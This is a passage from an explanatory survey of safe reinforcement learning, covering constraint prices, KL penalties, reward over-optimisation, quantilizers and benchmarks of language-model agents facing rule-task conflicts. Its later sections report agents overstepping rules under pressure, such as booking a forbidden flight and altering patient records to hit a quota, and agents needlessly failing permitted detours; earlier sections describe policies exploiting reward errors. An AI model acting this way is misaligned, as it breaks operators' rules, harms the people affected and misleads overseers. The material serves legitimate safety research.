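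Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared moving prices with fixed ones on four navigation tasks. The best fixed price differed from task to task, and only values close to it gave a high reward within the limit. The standard moving price matched the best fixed one on two tasks and beat it on the other two, apparently because the agent learned along a different path, so some movement in the price can help. PID reduced the oscillations, but in their view it "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it", because it needs careful tuning and did not consistently do better. *CSPO* (2026) likewise notes that PID reduces oscillations but adds more settings to tune.

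*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) offers some theory to guide the tuning. It proves that adding a proportional term is closely equivalent to a much older method that penalizes the square of the violation. The two methods take identical steps when a limit must hold exactly, and they can settle on the same solutions for "no more than" limits. A larger *P* damps the swings more, but too large a value can slow learning.

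The equivalence holds only if the agent takes a single learning step between price changes. Stooke and colleagues' agents took several, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the experiments that made the method popular.

The price is harder to keep stable when there is more than one limit. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with several limits on one policy, which followed them stably only in a narrow range of settings, such as an *I* of 0.001. Some engineers want a separate price for every situation, so that a robot isn't needlessly cautious on an empty street. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set these prices and finds that this worsens the oscillation, partly because the network tends to generalise and so sets the price too high in safe places near dangerous ones. The proposed remedy again includes a squared penalty.

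### Estimating what pushes the cost

A PID controller reacts to the cost without estimating what is driving it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, which treats everything that moves the cost, apart from the price, as a single disturbance. The controller estimates that disturbance from recent costs and sets the price to cancel it. If the delivery robot discovers a fast route through a crowd, the cost starts to climb faster than the price alone would account for, and the controller can respond before a large excess has accumulated.

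The method also tightens the limit gradually, starting the target at the agent's current cost and lowering it to the real limit. With a limit of 25, a starting cost of 60 and a tightening rate of 0.1 per round, the target would be about 51 after ten rounds and 26 after fifty.

Zhang and colleagues combined each controller with four standard learning algorithms. These are the percentages of training in violation of the limit on a task with a simulated racing car:

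| Learning algorithm | Standard update | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

PPO and TRPO improved a lot, though their runs varied a good deal, and the other two improved slightly. Even the best combination exceeded the limit for a third of its training, which would be unacceptable on a real pavement.

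In a separate test with PPO, removing the gradual target raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 per cent, so much of the benefit comes from moving towards full compliance gradually. Tuning still matters. Zhang and colleagues call the method robust because every setting they tried beat PID, but changing one setting from 1 to 0.01 cut the violation rate from 70 to 20 per cent.

### Why this is not dithering

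A robot that swings between recklessness and timidity is like a donkey that walks back and forth between hay and water. Both overshoot a balance point, correct, and then overshoot the other way. A wildly changing price wastes effort, as dithering does, because the agent spends whole rounds on safety or speed alone.

But the donkey dithers within a single life, while the multiplier changes between rounds of training, each of which may cover thousands of simulated journeys. A robot released after round 3 of the example would be reckless all day and one released after round 5 would be timid all day, but neither would necessarily switch too often between charging and delivering.

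The two problems have opposite remedies. Adding persistence stops an arbiter from dithering by making it slower to respond to a change in needs, but a swinging price already responds too slowly. If each standard update in the example used the previous round's cost instead of the latest one, the cost would reach 40 instead of 30, and the price would climb to 5 instead of 2. The proportional term works because it makes the price respond sooner.

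Fixing one problem therefore doesn't fix the other. A robot can shuttle pointlessly between its dock and its customers without any near misses, so even a perfectly steady price for near misses won't stop it. A well-designed latch for charging, in turn, won't steady that price.

The two come closer when the price keeps changing after training. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that adapt to a new task from the record of their experience, with their network frozen. After each episode, the standard update adjusts λ, up to a ceiling. The agent then multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a risky action with a predicted cost of 1 and a safe one with a predicted cost of 0 start equally likely, a λ of 2 cuts the chance of the risky one from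 50 to 12 per cent.

The moving price lowered the average cost in all five simulated environments, and the final reward in four, compared with the same kind of agent without it. Integral control can overshoot here too, so a single robot with this system could be reckless one day and timid two days later, though this is slower than rapid alternation between tasks. A more pressing worry is that the price, λ, starts at zero in every deployment, so it can't protect anyone until the robot has finished an episode over its limit.

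### The checkpoint that gets released

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved at one moment in training, and a company normally releases just one. Under the standard update, the policy averages exactly 20 near misses per thousand deliveries over the six rounds of the example's cycle, so training as a whole meets the limit. But the checkpoint from round 2 or 3 has 30 near misses per thousand deliveries.

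Much of the theory has the same gap. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that the usual guarantees apply to a mixture, in which the engineer stores every policy from training and picks one at random to run. The mixture meets the limit on average, but any one policy in it may break the limit badly. In a simulation from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method's final policy broke the limit because of oscillation, while PID barely oscillated.

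Smoothing the price, λ, isn't always enough. The reckless, moderate and timid policies scored 10, 4 and 0 on the task and 0, 4 and 10 on safety. If each point of safety is worth λ points on the task, the reckless policy is best whenever λ is below 1 and the timid one whenever it is above. An agent that finds the best policy for each λ will jump between the two extremes as λ passes 1, however slowly λ changes.

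Lu and colleagues avoid such jumps by adding a small reward for randomness, so that each price has a single best policy, which changes gradually as the price changes. One version of their method also pulls the price slightly towards zero in every round. At the end, the engineer fixes the price and trains a fresh policy for release. Lu and colleagues prove that this policy comes close to earning the best reward and meeting the limits. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on training steps by about 4 for a version that nearly perfects the policy between price changes, and by about 11 for a simpler one. The proofs cover problems small enough to list every state, and some simple policies for larger problems, but not the large networks that would control a robot. The limit also applies only on average, so the policy may still mix reckless and timid behaviour.

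Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should try to minimise violations throughout training or choose the best checkpoint afterwards. Choosing afterwards is reasonable in simulation, where violations hurt nobody. But if an engineer measures fifty checkpoints on a few journeys each, some that exceed the limit will pass by luck, so she should test the chosen one again on new journeys before release. With most of these methods, the price stops adjusting once training ends. If the streets become busier, the robot's near misses may rise above the limit and stay there until somebody measures them and retrains the robot.

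## Penalties for straying from familiar behaviour

A robot's predictions and its measured near-miss rate are most reliable for situations and actions that are common in its training data, and can be badly wrong elsewhere. Engineers therefore often add an *in-distribution penalty*, which lowers the score of behaviour that differs from the training data or from a reference policy.

Prediction errors do more damage than their average size suggests. A learned agent picks the action with the highest predicted value, which favours actions it has overrated. Suppose ten untested shortcuts are each worth 8 points, and the robot's estimates are off by up to 5 points either way. The best-looking shortcut will typically seem worth about 12, so the robot will prefer it to a familiar street that it correctly values at 10.

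### Pessimism about rarely tried actions

A robot that learned on the pavement would take the shortcut, earn 8 points and lower its estimate. In *offline learning*, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't test its predictions, so the overestimate stays. A common remedy is to make the estimates pessimistic, for example with

cautious value = estimated value − *c* ÷ √*n*

where *n* is the number of times the action appears in the recordings and *c* sets the degree of caution. Let *c* be 8. A street with 400 recorded trips and an average of 10 points has a cautious value of 9.6. An alley with four trips and an average of 13 has a cautious value of 9, so the robot takes the street. If the alley had 100 trips with the same average, its cautious value would be 12.2 and the robot would take it.

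Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so engineers often measure uncertainty by how much several separately trained networks disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to language models that write several answers and submit the one a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a network trained to predict people's ratings. Earlier research cited in the paper found that combining several reward models also reduces the exploitation of scoring errors but doesn't eliminate it.

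A robot that is pessimistic about unfamiliar routes may never discover that an alley is better. This is hard to avoid when the robot learns only from fixed recordings, and missing a good route usually does less damage than trusting a bad one. But pessimism about reward doesn't by itself protect pedestrians. The engineer also has to add the uncertainty to the predicted harm, because four trips without a near miss are weak evidence that the alley is safe.

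### Distance from a reference policy

Language-model developers more often penalise distance from a reference policy. They first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reference is usually the language model as it was before the second step. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the language model close to the answers the reward model was trained on, where its language is also known to be reasonable.

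The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If π(*a*) is the new policy's probability of action *a* and π₀(*a*) is the reference policy's, then

KL = sum over all actions of π(*a*) × log(π(*a*) ÷ π₀(*a*))

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the reference policy takes the main street 90 per cent of the time and the alley 10 per cent. A policy that splits its trips evenly is 0.51 nats away, and one that always takes the alley is 2.3 nats away. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) sets out the standard convention that the divergence is infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes.

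The agent then maximises

average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is another weighted sum, so a large enough reward can outbid the penalty.

### Why the best policy is a reweighted reference

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Imagine adding a tiny amount of probability to action *a*. Per unit of probability, the objective changes by

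*R*(*a*) − β × (log(π(*a*) ÷ π₀(*a*)) + 1)

where *R*(*a*) is the reward. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever one action gains, another loses. If this expression were larger for one action than for another, the agent could do better by moving probability to it. At the best policy no such move helps, so the expression has the same value for every action. Rearranging gives

log π(*a*) = log π₀(*a*) + *R*(*a*) ÷ β + a constant

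and therefore

π(*a*) is proportional to π₀(*a*) × exp(*R*(*a*) ÷ β)

The best policy is the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. A large β leaves the reference almost unchanged. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-reward action that the reference ever takes.

### When the penalty blocks an emergency stop

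Suppose a child runs in front of the robot, and the reference policy stops in such an emergency only 1 per cent of the time. If the robot can only stop or carry on, the formula gives

odds of stopping = (1 ÷ 99) × exp(advantage ÷ β)

where the advantage is how much more reward stopping earns than carrying on. Stopping becomes the likelier action only when the advantage exceeds β × log 99, or about 4.6β.

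| Reward advantage of stopping | Chance that the robot stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2β | 7% |
| 4.6β | 50% |
| 7β | 92% |
| 11.5β | 99.9% |

Let β, the weight on the penalty, be 5 points, and suppose a collision loses the robot 1,000 points. If carrying on has a 2 per cent chance of a collision, it loses 20 points on average. Stopping loses 1 point for the delay, so it is better by 19 points. Without the penalty, the robot would always stop. With it, the robot stops 31 per cent of the time, because 19 is less than the 23 points needed to make stopping as likely as carrying on. Doubling β to make the robot safer would instead reduce how often it stops to about 6 per cent of the time.

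A Lagrange multiplier on collisions would help only if emergencies were common enough in training to push the average collision rate over its limit. Pessimistic value estimates cause less trouble here. If the recordings contain no children running into the road, stopping and carrying on are about equally untested, so pessimism lowers both values by a similar amount.

Human drivers would nearly always stop for a child, so a reference policy that copied them perfectly would cause no conflict. The 1 per cent can arise when the recordings contain thousands of hours of ordinary driving and hardly any emergencies, so the network trained on them mostly learns to keep driving. A more confident network might assign stopping a probability of one in a million, which raises the threshold to 13.8β. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert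 Demonstrations*, showed that common types of learned reference policy can make training slow and unstable. When they used a non-parametric reference policy instead, KL-penalised agents did much better on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

Engineers could stage emergencies for the human drivers and add the recordings. They could also raise the reference policy's chance of stopping to 10 per cent everywhere, which lowers the threshold to 2.2β, but the robot would then stop unnecessarily more often. If an unnecessary stop loses the robot 10 points and β is 5, the chance of one at each decision would rise from 0.14 to 1.5 per cent. A shield that brakes after the policy has chosen avoids this trade-off, because the penalty doesn't affect the shield.

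The penalty also preserves some of the reference policy's bad behaviour. If the reference passes too close to people 5 per cent of the time, and each close pass loses 2β in reward, the best policy still passes too close 0.7 per cent of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes more generally that, once training is near its optimum, an agent with a KL penalty can make bad outputs rarer only by giving up some of its penalised reward.

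The same formula is the best argument for the penalty. If the reference policy never mounts the kerb at speed, no finite reward will make the best policy do it, even if a fault in the delivery counter awards a million points for it. This protection is useful when engineers trust the reference policy more than the reward.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an early experiment on how far a language model can safely move from its reference. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against a small model's score and checked the results with the gold model.

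The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score fitted

best of *n* answers: *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

with different constants *a* and *b* for each method. For instance, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, choosing the best of *n* answers works best at a *d* of 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and by a *d* of 5 the whole improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula with data up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats.

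Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. The language model's size had little effect on where the gold score peaked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's comparisons, so removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem.

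These results support staying near the reference policy, but they don't show that a KL penalty is the best way to do it. Gao and colleagues found that adding the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made the score settle earlier, much like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Stopping early is still useful, and in real training nobody has a gold model to show where the peak is.

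The experiment also shows why a limit in nats is hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than choosing among *n* answers to achieve a similar improvement, so 10 nats can mean mild optimisation with one method and severe over-optimisation with another. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

### Rare but enormous errors

The damage a reward error can do depends on how common extreme errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the measured reward into the true value and an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than exponentially, so that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, some policies earn an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence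 from the reference policy, but are no better than it.

Suppose a fault in the delivery counter credits the robot with a million points, and the reference policy triggers it once in a million decisions. A new policy triggers it once in a thousand and otherwise behaves identically. Its average reward is about 999 points higher, although the robot delivers no more parcels. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.006 nats, so the penalty is about 0.03 points when β is 5.

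The penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in that case, relaxing the penalty lets the true value rise without limit, provided it has no ceiling. They tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of text sequences, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A model that used the best of these in 1 per cent of its answers would be more than 13 nats from its reference and gain only about 0.02 points.

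This is fairly reassuring about those two models, but in practice errors probably depend on quality, and future rewards may be less well behaved. The proof also shows only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, and training may not find them. A ceiling on the reward removes this particular danger. If the counter could never credit more than 500 points, triggering the fault once in a thousand decisions would add at most half a point to the average.

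### Copying people the agent doesn't fully understand

A KL penalty is only as good as its reference policy, and most reference policies are predictions of what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the penalty unreliable for very capable agents. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor must assign some probability to actions that people would never take, because it can't rule them out. A capable agent can look for the most rewarding of these actions and make it more likely.

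Suppose trusted drivers never mount the kerb, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a 1 per cent chance on an unfamiliar street. A robot that mounts the kerb there 1 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite divergence from the drivers. The model is accurate by the usual standard, since the drivers' divergence from it is only 0.01 nats, but that standard doesn't limit what the robot may do.

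Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each theory of how the drivers behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave that way until some unprecedented event and then maximise reward. Recordings from before the event fit both theories equally well. An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then switch to nearly maximal reward, with only a limited, one-off increase in KL divergence. The limit depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. More recordings barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

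Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, and its reward was how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Its total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text). The agent used much of this allowance early on to establish a pattern in which the teacher said nothing and the student often replied with nothing. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. After that, staying silent added very little divergence, because the original model would also predict silence. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

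In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silent replies were at least as frequent. A low KL per token is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour over a whole shift. But silence is not catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the failure in full. The experiment establishes that a simple, unhelpful habit can require little KL divergence, but not that a robot could carry out a dangerous plan with as little.

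They still prefer KL to *total variation distance*, a common alternative that limits the total probability an agent can move. With a limit of 1 per cent, an agent could move the full 1 per cent to the most rewarding action, even if a perfectly trustworthy reference policy never takes it. The KL penalty rules out any action that the reference policy never takes.

One proposed solution is a more cautious copy of the driver. It keeps several plausible models of the driver and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them does. Suppose three models give "carry on" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, "wait" 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and "mount the kerb" 0, 0 and 0.1. The minimums are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, which leaves a 0.3 probability that the robot asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, the robot will never take an action that the real driver would rule out. Requests for help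 become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and a person can't answer in time when a child runs into the road.

### Sampling from the better part of a distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different way to stay close to familiar behaviour. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction. From 1,000 recorded routes, a 0.1-quantilizer would pick one of the best 100.

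This makes each action at most ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. With a 0.01-quantilizer, the expected harm could be 100 times as high. The limit applies to every action separately, whereas a KL penalty limits an average. In the faulty delivery counter example, a 0.1-quantilizer would trigger the fault at most once in 100,000 decisions, not once in a thousand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody has inspected each apple.

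The limit weakens with repetition. If a robot uses a 0.1-quantilizer for three decisions in a row, a particular harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. Ranking whole days of driving avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over whole days. A quantilizer can also fail to make an emergency stop. If the reference policy stops 1 per cent of the time and stopping ranks highest, stopping makes up only a tenth of the top 10 per cent, so a 0.1-quantilizer stops only one time in ten. To stop more than half the time, it has to sample from less than the top 2 per cent, which allows other harms to become more than fifty times as likely.

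*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with plain imitation and full optimisation in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one task, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimiser in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, when using the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory guaranteed a quantilizer's performance. The trained networks only approximated a true quantilizer, which may explain the gap.

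Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the method would sacrifice too much performance because it limits all of an agent's planning. This objection is strong for an AI system that has to find new solutions, but weaker for a delivery robot whose recorded routes are already good enough for its customers.

### What training recipes do now

Since 2025, many developers have weakened or dropped the KL penalty when training language models to reason. *DAPO* (2025) omits it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Its reward also directly checks whether the final answer is correct, so there is no reward model to exploit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists five projects that dropped the penalty and two that kept it, all with good results. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation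 for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also drops the penalty, setting β to zero when training agents that use tools.

The penalty can slow learning. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a β of 0.001 pulled a partly trained model back towards its reference, and the model's scores on competition mathematics stalled. The developers released models trained without the penalty. *Kevin* (2025), on training a model to write code for graphics processors, reports a similar plateau at the same β. Limiting the size of each training update kept that model stable instead.

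Removing the penalty has caused problems in other settings. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. In *APO* (2025), a model for images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty at first, but then forgot earlier knowledge and did worse on general tests, which early reasoning scores alone would not have shown.

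In other studies, the penalty made little difference. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model averaged 53.4 per cent on mathematics tests with the penalty and 54.0 per cent without it. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that it had no noticeable effect on training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adjusts the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

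Some of the disagreement may come from how engineers program the penalty. They can't feasibly compute the exact KL divergence over every possible answer, so they estimate it from sampled answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct estimate can still push the model in the wrong direction. The simplest estimate has no effect on average when it is placed in one part of the training objective, and the noise it adds made training unstable. Training stayed stable when the same estimate was subtracted from the reward instead, and the models did better on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Experiments in which the penalty seemed useless may therefore have used a faulty version of it.

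A correctly programmed KL penalty can still fail. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a model became unstable even with a β of 0.1, while a β of 1 kept it stable but stopped it from improving. One reason is that KL divergence increases only a little when a model loses variety. If the reference policy uses eight equally likely methods and the model settles on one, the divergence is only log 8, or 2.1 nats, even if that method is a poor shortcut. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a β of 0.001 did not prevent a collapse after about 900 steps, though a stronger penalty stabilised a different setup.

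Most of these experiments test whether the penalty keeps training stable, not whether it limits harm. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.0046 is enough to make a 1 per cent action the more likely choice in a single decision. At the optimum, such a weak penalty would hardly obstruct either an emergency stop or a dangerous shortcut. Good results without the penalty in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, are also weak evidence about a robot whose reward leaves out some of the harm it can do.

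In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers kept a small penalty (β = 0.0001) but periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, because the penalty had begun to dominate training. One reset restored coding scores after a sharp fall. The researchers suggest that dropping the penalty suits raw models, whereas their own model could already reason coherently. But Skywork's model came from the same family and still stalled, so the weaker penalty and the resets probably matter as well.

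Resetting the reference policy is risky if the penalty is meant for safety, because each reset makes the drifted policy the new reference. Suppose a robot takes a dangerous shortcut once in 10,000 decisions, and each stage of training can triple the odds before the penalty prevents further change. After five stages, with a reset between each, the robot could take the shortcut in 2.4 per cent of decisions without ever moving far from its current reference. Engineers who reset the reference policy should therefore test each new one as thoroughly as the original, and also measure the robot's distance from the original.

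## Language-model agents when the task and a safety rule conflict

Penalties and multipliers shape an agent during training, but people who deploy a language model usually give it written rules. The delivery company might use one to plan the robot's routes, with the instruction "deliver every parcel by four o'clock" and the rule "never drive past the school at closing time". Neither has a weight attached, so the model has to decide which to follow when they conflict, and the company can't look up how it will decide.

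The operator's standing rules normally go into a *system prompt*, a text placed before the conversation, and the job arrives in a user's message. Researchers test language-model agents with jobs that conflict with these rules. For example, if a rule forbids a delivery agent from using a street on its route, the agent should take another street if one is open. If none is, it should leave the parcels undelivered and report why.

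### A detour that the models missed

Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, asked six models to reach a green square in a grid four squares wide. The system prompt contained one of three absolute rules: never step on a red tile, never pick up the blue key, or always pick up the yellow ball before opening a door. Each rule had two layouts in which the agent could reach the goal without breaking the rule and two in which it could not. Each model played every layout ten times with the rule and ten times without it, for a total of 1,440 episodes.

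In one layout, red tiles blocked the most direct path, but a clear detour led round them. The models reached the goal in 80 per cent of episodes without the rule and in only 14 per cent with it, because they mostly failed to find the detour. In the sharper conflicts, many of them looped without making progress. A ban like this need not reduce performance so much. In Crabbe's simulation, an agent that simply kept out of the danger zone performed almost as well as it did without the restriction.

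Two models that reason at length before answering, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, kept the rules in 100 and 97 per cent of episodes respectively. The other four kept them in between 67 and 75 per cent. But in the layouts with a permitted route, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking's task success rate fell from over 80 per cent to 20 per cent when a rule was added.

Some of the obedience was incompetence. Llama 4 Scout left the blue key alone in 95 per cent of episodes and Llama 4 Maverick in only 30, so Scout looks far safer. Potham found that Scout often couldn't manage to pick things up at all. The episodes without the rule help to correct for this, because an evaluator can calculate

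share of violations prevented = 1 − (violation rate with the rule ÷ violation rate without it)

Suppose Scout took the key in 6 per cent of episodes without the rule. It took the key in 5 per cent with the rule, so the rule would have prevented a sixth of its violations. If Maverick took the key in every episode without the rule and in 70 per cent with it, the rule would have prevented 30 per cent of its violations, and Maverick would be more responsive to the rule than Scout.

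All six models scored 100 per cent on the rule about the ball. Potham suggests that "always do this first" may be easier to follow than "never do that". However, in two of the four layouts the ball was behind a locked door, so an agent that did nothing there got full marks. The three rules also require different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The study ran ten episodes per layout on models from early 2025, so the scores matter less now than the method of running every test with and without the rule.

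### When no permitted route is left

An agent often discovers only partway through a task that it can't finish within the rules. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) took three existing sets of agent tasks (planning trips, using websites and calling software tools), added a medical scenario, and imposed strict rules that conflicted with the goals. One agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It searched the trains, learned that the fastest would arrive five hours late, tried some alternatives and then decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the request was not urgent, the agent also found no permitted route, but it reported this.

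Jiang and Tang measured the share of rule checks that each agent passed and the share of goals it reached. An agent could earn credit for a goal even if it broke rules on the way. When the task was impossible, it earned credit for refusing with a sound explanation. These are their results, published in March 2026, for agents without any added safeguards:

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
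|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Under pressure, GPT-4o broke more rules and reached more goals, so it appears to have traded compliance for task success. Gemini 2.5 Pro also broke more rules under pressure, but it reached fewer goals.

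GPT-4o also read the agents' written reasoning and scored, from 0 to 5, how far each one acknowledged a rule and then argued for overriding it. Qwen3 8B averaged 1.6 and GPT-4o itself averaged 4.6. Jiang and Tang conclude that small models tend to lose track of the rules, while capable ones justify breaking them, and that better reasoning therefore speeds up the decline.

The table only partly supports this conclusion. A model that starts out keeping 43 per cent of its rules has less room to fall. Even under high pressure, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more of their rules than the other three did under low pressure. Having GPT-4o grade its own excuses is also a weakness, though Jiang and Tang checked a small sample of its scores against people's.

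Jiang and Tang tried several remedies. When agents were asked to criticise their plans before acting, rule-keeping under high pressure fell from 54.5 to 52.9 per cent for GPT-4o and rose from 32.8 to 33.4 per cent for Qwen3 32B. They take the GPT-4o result as confirmation that reflection can make matters worse, but a change of 1.6 percentage points is weak evidence for that. Stating the rules more prominently raised Qwen3 32B's rate to 40.9 per cent but did not help GPT-4o.

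Their main proposal is to shield the decision from pressure by having a separate planner choose what to do without seeing the urgent messages or the repeated failed attempts. Under high pressure, this raised rule-keeping from 46.8 to 55.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 54.5 to 56.1 for GPT-4o and from 32.8 to 35.4 for Qwen3 32B. Qwen's gap between low and high pressure shrank from 13 points to under 5, but about two thirds of that reduction came from a worse score under low pressure.

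So the benefit is modest, but the idea suits the delivery robot. The part of its software that decides whether it may pass the school needs the map, the time and the rule. It also needs to know if a parcel is urgent medicine, but it doesn't need the customers' complaints. The designer has to separate facts that bear on harm from messages that only make failure sound worse.

### Targets that honest work can't reach

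Companies often judge work by a numerical target, which an agent can sometimes reach only by cheating. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) built 40 such scenarios in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Each gives the agent a role with ethical, legal or safety rules, a multi-step task and a performance target. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file meet the medical criterion. An honest agent would invite those 30 and miss the quota, but one agent altered the other patients' records so that they qualified.

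Every scenario has a version that demands the target outright and a version that only mentions what depends on it. Four language models judge each run on a scale from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a deliberate violation. No model's verdict on its own runs counts. A 2026 revision of the benchmark covers twelve models, including these eight:

| Model | All runs | Target mentioned | Target demanded |
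|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7's clean record is impressive but doesn't establish a rate of zero. If a model's chance of failing in a scenario is *p*, it passes all 40 with probability

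(1 − *p*)⁴⁰

which stays above 2.5 per cent until *p* reaches about 8.8 per cent. A model that fails in one such scenario out of twenty could easily have produced the same record.

The wording of the target affected whether the agent broke the rules, but not always in the same direction. In 50 pairs of runs, the agent broke the rules only when the prompt demanded that it meet the target, and in 30 pairs only when the prompt merely mentioned the target. Li and colleagues suggest that a blunt demand sometimes triggers a model's training to refuse when a gentle hint doesn't.

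The setting mattered even more. In two scenarios that required nearly the same check on experimental data, the agents committed violations in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal. An evaluator who used only the grant scenario would have thought the models fairly safe.

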